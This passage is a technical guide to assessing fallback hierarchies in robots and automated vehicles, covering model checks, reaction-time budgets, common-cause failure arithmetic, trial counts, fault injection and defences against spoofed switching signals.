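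Their paper illustrates the concept with a worked example but includes no road trials. The concept is demanding for manufacturers, because an adequate stopping system has to recognise workers, barriers and following traffic. German rules for remotely driven vehicles already require a function that performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, but they don't specify in detail how it should work.

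## Judging whether a hierarchy can be relied on

It makes sense for an assessor, such as a safety engineer or a regulator, to check a finished hierarchy's models and controllers before testing its switches, because a mistake in a model can make every test built on it misleading.

### Checking the models and controllers

The assessor should ask for machine-readable environment models and for proof that each model allows everything the one above it allows. The check fails if a tool finds a sequence of events that the upper model allows but the lower one does not. The designer must then add the missing steps to the lower model and recompute its controller and all the controllers above it.

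The checking tool also needs testing, because it is easy to compare two models in the wrong direction. For example, a tool built from the swapped definition that D'Ippolito and colleagues printed in 2014 would accept an upside-down hierarchy. The assessor can give the tool two small models in the wrong order and see whether it rejects them.

Correctly ordered models may still not fit the world. To check this, the assessor can replay recordings of real operation through each one. If a recording contradicts the tier 1 model, that model leaves out something that really happens. The designer has to add it, even if tier 1's goal then turns out to be unachievable.

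The controllers have to be compatible in every state the system can reach, so the assessor should ask for the results of a model-checking search for actions that a higher controller permits and a lower one forbids. In the two-corridor example, the search would find the robot's second step north. To repair the conflict, the designer keeps the lower controller and recomputes the upper one to permit only actions that the lower one allows. Only deleting the conflicting action could leave the upper controller unable to reach its goal.

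Hand-written or trained controllers may have no state machine to search. In that case, the assessor should ask for the set of states from which each fallback succeeds, and for evidence that the tier above it keeps the system within that set.

### Comparing detection delay with the time available

The assessor should ask how the system would detect the failure of each assumption. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying the signal and its update rate, the rule for deciding that the assumption no longer holds, the response and its deadline, and who confirms or resolves the event. If the designer can't name a signal, the system may never step down, so the assumption needs a time limit or a new sensor.

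The response also has to finish in time. Car engineers use the fault-tolerant time interval, roughly the time between a fault and the harm it could cause if nothing intervened. Shinde and colleagues propose recording, for each test, how long the vehicle took to detect the fault, start the fallback and reach a safe state, and where it stopped.

An average reaction time can hide a failure. Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 m/s, can brake at 2 m/s², and has 2 metres to stop when a person steps into its path. Braking takes 1 metre, which leaves 0.5 seconds to detect the person and start braking. If this takes 0.3 seconds on average but 0.55 seconds at worst, the robot will pass a typical test but could still hit a person at about 0.6 m/s. Limiting its speed to 1.9 m/s would prevent this. The worst-case reaction time has to cover the whole path from sensor to brakes, including delays caused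 by old data, the network and a busy processor.

Detection can also be slow because a broken assumption has no visible effect at first. The three-place robot, for example, slipped two actions before its pick-up failed. A model checker can find the longest such delay at each tier. If the delay has no upper limit, the designer should add a sensor or have the controller run a regular test.

### Testing every step down

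A hierarchy with n tiers above tier 0 has n(n + 1)/2 possible steps down, because one event can take the system down several tiers. The survey robot has ten, and its printed run covers four of them. The warehouse has six:

| Step down | How to cause it |
|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | Jam one slot |
| 3 to 1 | Disable every slot at once |
| 3 to 0 | Close the aisle between the supply area and the slots |
| 2 to 1 | Jam one slot, then disable the rest |
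| 2 to 0 | Jam one slot, then close the aisle |
| 1 to 0 | Disable every slot, then close the aisle |

If the designer says that one of these events can't happen, the assessor should ask why. For the others, the assessor needs a recording that shows the event, which tier took over, and the position and load the new controller assumed for the robot.

If the system switches to the wrong tier, a model probably has a missing or an extra transition. If it switches to the right tier but the lower controller has the wrong position or load, that controller didn't track the run properly. If the robot falls over or drops something even though every command was correct in the model, the lower tier needs a settling phase or the feedback controllers need improvement.

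Ferreira and Fallahi cite research in which safety after a fault depended on the timing of the minimal risk manoeuvre and how the vehicle stopped. Testers should therefore cause each violation at awkward moments, such as when the robot is turning with a full load, and sometimes cause a second before the robot has settled from the first.

### Testing every step up

For each return, the assessor should ask what evidence allows it, who approves it and how often the system may try. The tests should then interfere with the return:

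- **Bring the fault back while the planner is working.** The software should discard the new controller.
- **Move the robot or change its load while the higher tier is off.** The returning controller should start from the real situation.
- **Clear the fault only briefly.** The system should stay at the lower tier.

*LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) shows why a brief recovery is worth testing. A simulated vehicle with two simultaneous sensor faults misbehaved from 170 to 300 seconds into the run, but its speed was steady from 190 to 230 seconds. A rule that restored the top tier after 30 seconds of steady speed would have done so about ten seconds before the speed became unsteady again. A longer wait would help, but checking the sensors would be better, since they caused the problem.

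If a return keeps failing these tests, the designer can make it manual or remove it. The assessor should also check that a returning function has the same goal as before. The flight directors on flight 447 came back with a different one.

### When every tier is disabled

The loop in the 2014 framework sends no commands at tier 0. The assessor should ask what each motor, brake and gripper does then, and test the answer by stopping the control software mid-movement, with a load, on a slope and with a nearly empty battery.

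*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that no single response is safe for every robot. A stationary arm can usually stop at once, but a balancing robot would fall, and a robot holding something hot may have to put it down first. If the robot fails the test, the designer can build a better response into the hardware and low-level controllers. For example, brakes can close when the power fails, and a watchdog timer can trigger a preset response when the main software stops responding. These parts need enough reserve power to complete the response and shouldn't depend on a network.

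The drone autopilot PX4 responds to many failures by first holding position, so that a pilot can intervene, and then carrying out a final action. *Glitch in the Sky* (2026) reports that PX4's source code also contains undocumented fallback behaviour, so an assessor should test what the drone does rather than rely on the manual.

### Failures that disable the fallback too

Suppose the main controller fails once per 1,000 hours and the fallback fails 1 in 1,000 times it is needed. If these failures are independent, both controllers fail together once per million hours. But if 5% of the main controller's failures also disable the fallback, both fail together about once per 20,000 hours.

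Engineers call this 5% the beta factor, β. With λ for the main controller's failure rate and p for the fallback's own chance of failing on demand, the rate of joint failures is

λ · (β + (1 − β) · p).

The table shows the average time between joint failures for different values of β.

| Main failures that also disable the fallback (β) | Fallback fails on 1 in 1,000 demands | Fallback fails on 1 in 10,000 demands |
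|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 hours | 10,000,000 hours |
| 0.1% | 500,000 hours | 910,000 hours |
| 1% | 91,000 hours | 99,000 hours |
| 5% | 19,600 hours | 20,000 hours |
| 12% | 8,270 hours | 8,330 hours |

When 5% of failures are shared, making the fallback ten times more reliable barely reduces joint failures, while lowering the shared portion to 1% cuts them by more than a factor of four. Money is then far better spent on separating the two controllers than on perfecting the fallback.

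Designers tend to underestimate the share of failures that have a common cause. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and suggested values from 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, where an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. The study's figures describe groups of similar components, such as valves, so they don't transfer directly to two controllers with different designs, but an assessor still shouldn't accept a low value without evidence.

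The assessor should ask for a list of everything that both tiers use, including power supplies, clocks, processors, sensors, maps and training data. The environment belongs on the list too. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a car that responds to a steering failure by braking to a stop. A slippery road impairs both steering and braking, so the car may crash despite its fallback.

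A fallback hierarchy is particularly exposed to failures that affect several tiers at once, because a lower tier takes over exactly when the environment assumptions have broken. Tests in good conditions will make the lower tier look more reliable than it is. The designer can separate the parts that the tiers share or give the fallback more safety margin. If neither is possible, the safety calculation has to include the shared failures.

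### How many trials a claim needs

A fallback that fails on 1 in 1,000 demands has a 0.999ⁿ chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure. This falls below 5% at 2,995 trials. So about 3,000 failure-free trials are enough to claim, at 95% confidence, that the fallback fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain the corresponding rule in ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles:

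amount of testing = −ln(α) / (highest acceptable failure rate),

where α is the accepted risk of passing a system that isn't good enough, here 0.05.

A fallback needs to be much better than the target to pass reliably. Even one that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. If the assessor allows one failure, the test requires about 4,740 trials, but this fallback's chance of passing rises from 74% to 92%.

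The assessor has to choose the rule before testing starts. As Betschinske and colleagues point out, adding trials after a failure increases the risk of passing a bad system. If the failure is serious, the designer has to fix the system and start the count again.

The 3,000 trials cover only one switch. The survey robot has ten steps down and four single-tier steps up, so supporting the same claim for each of these 14 switches would take about 42,000 trials. The trials also have to differ in ways that matter, because running one scenario 3,000 times in a simulator with no randomness amounts to a single trial. Testers should therefore group their cases by cause and check that they cover the important causes.

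Updates can invalidate earlier results about a hierarchy's reliability. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) calls for detection errors, response delays and the feasibility of recovery to be checked together whenever the main controller, the monitor or the backup changes. For instance, an unchanged backup can become too slow when a new main controller drives faster.

### Fault injection and fallbacks that rarely run

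If the main controller fails once per 1,000 hours, waiting for 3,000 natural demands on the fallback would take three million hours of operation, or about four months for a fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night. Testers therefore cause faults deliberately to see how the system responds, a method called fault injection.

A tester records a normal run, repeats it with a fault at a chosen moment, and compares the two. Typical faults are a biased sensor, a wrong timestamp, a slow processor, a weak motor or a lost connection. A fallback hierarchy also needs tests in which every component works but an assumption about the environment fails, as when an aisle expected to be open is closed.

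Most trials have to run in simulation. Fewer can use hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects the real control computer to a simulated vehicle, and fewer still use the complete robot. *FaultGene* (2026) uses a language model to generate hardware-in-the-loop tests for automated driving, which cut the preparation time per fault type from an estimated 12 hours to 10 minutes. The generated tests showed the same trends as earlier ones, but the absolute values differed.

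Each trial also has to last long enough for failures to appear. In another run from *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*, the simulated vehicle coped with a delayed sensor signal for the first 120 seconds, but its engine speed deviated unacceptably between 175 and 375 seconds, so a two-minute test would have missed the failure.

A fallback that works on the day of the test can break later without anyone noticing. Hauge and colleagues counted 795 dangerous failures of a kind that automatic checks miss and that typically come to light only in a functional test or when someone needs the equipment. Suppose a fallback breaks silently once per 10,000 hours on average, and staff test it every T hours and repair any fault they find. The chance that it is broken when the system needs it is then about

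T / 20,000.

With a weekly test, this is 0.8%. Keeping it down to 1 in 1,000 requires a test every 20 hours.

The easiest way to test a fallback tier often is to use it regularly. A warehouse robot could, for example, spend the first few minutes of each shift at tier 2. The lower controllers track position and load on every run, so the software can also compare their records with the sensor readings without switching to them.

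### What recent fault-injection studies found

The delivery robot that Jäger and colleagues tested in 2026 stayed within 1 metre of its path with either backup alone, but not always when it switched from one to the other. These are the counts from the real robot, with faults injected into the main controller and a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds:

| Backups | Times a backup took over | Violations of the 1-metre limit |
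|---|---|---|
| Slower only | 41 | 0 |
| Faster only | 45 | 0 |
| Both | 43 | 3 |

If all the takeovers had been equally risky, the chance of all three violations falling in the last group would have been only about 3.5%. Testing each backup separately would not have revealed the problem. The simulation did not reveal it either, since the combination went through 28 interventions on a difficult path without a violation.

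With a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds, the robot had no violations in 70 interventions across the three setups. By the rule for failure-free trials, this shows only that the violation rate is below about 4%, assuming the interventions were independent. The backups had no faults, so the experiment doesn't show what a shared failure would do.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* tested faulty commands that were safe to carry out but made the trip fail, such as a command to skip a required checkpoint. It tested each method on 108 simulated trips. With a Simplex layer that checked only for immediate danger, 44% of trips succeeded, the same as with no protection, because the layer never detected these faults. A monitor that also predicted whether the vehicle could still complete the trip raised the success rate to 73%.

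The fallback had started in every trip that still failed, so counting successful activations would have given it an excellent score despite those failures. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends reporting response time, false alarms, safety margins, task success and recovery success.

Neither study tested a hierarchy with a separate environment model for each tier. There is also little basis for comparing results across designs. In their review of contingency planning, Zheng and colleagues call for standard benchmarks.

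### Attackers who fake a violation or a recovery

A hierarchy steps down when it detects a violation, so anyone who can fake a violation can force it into a weaker mode. A false "slot jammed" message, for example, would stop the warehouse robot from completing orders. Faking a recovery is often more dangerous, because it can bring back a tier whose assumption is still false. An attacker might also hide a real violation so the system never steps down.

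*Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) describes earlier real-world tests in which false messages, hijacking and denial of service compromised drones in flight. *Glitch in the Sky* examines electrical interference with a flight controller's chip. If an attacker timed the interference to hit during a failsafe check, the drone could fail to respond to a critical sensor failure.

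Software flaws can weaken a fallback even without an attacker. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) used an automated agent to search PX4 and ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, for logic flaws. People checked its findings and confirmed 105 previously unknown flaws. In eight of them, the software failed to properly apply a safeguard, such as the virtual boundary that keeps a drone inside a permitted area. Another flaw could prevent a drone from pausing on command.

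The assessor should ask where each switching signal comes from and who could alter it. Authentication lets the system reject messages from unverified senders, and a counter or timestamp lets it reject a "clear" message that an attacker has recorded and resent. Secure start-up and separate networks make it harder to tamper with the software.

A second, physically different sensor also helps, but the designer has to decide how to combine the two. If a switch requires both signals, an attacker will find it harder to trigger falsely but easier to block, because suppressing one signal is enough. For safety, it usually makes sense to step down when either sensor detects a violation and to step up only when both show that it has ended.

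This rule still lets an attacker force the system down, so the lower tiers have to be safe and useful for long periods. The assessor should estimate how much effort it would take to keep the system in those tiers. If every return takes 20 minutes, three well-timed fake violations an hour are enough. Doubling the wait after each failed return can make the attack even easier. If the waits start at one minute and the robot calls a person after the fifth failure, an attacker who fakes a violation after every return can put it out of full service in about half an hour.

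*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes handing control to a verified backup as soon as a detector flags the main module as faulty or compromised. This works only if an attacker can't also reach the backup or the detector. Both should therefore have their own access credentials and as few network connections as possible, and no remote command should be able to switch off collision protection.

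The test plan should include faked, repeated and missing signals for every switch. Testers should run these trials in a closed area, where a robot that responds badly can't hurt anyone.
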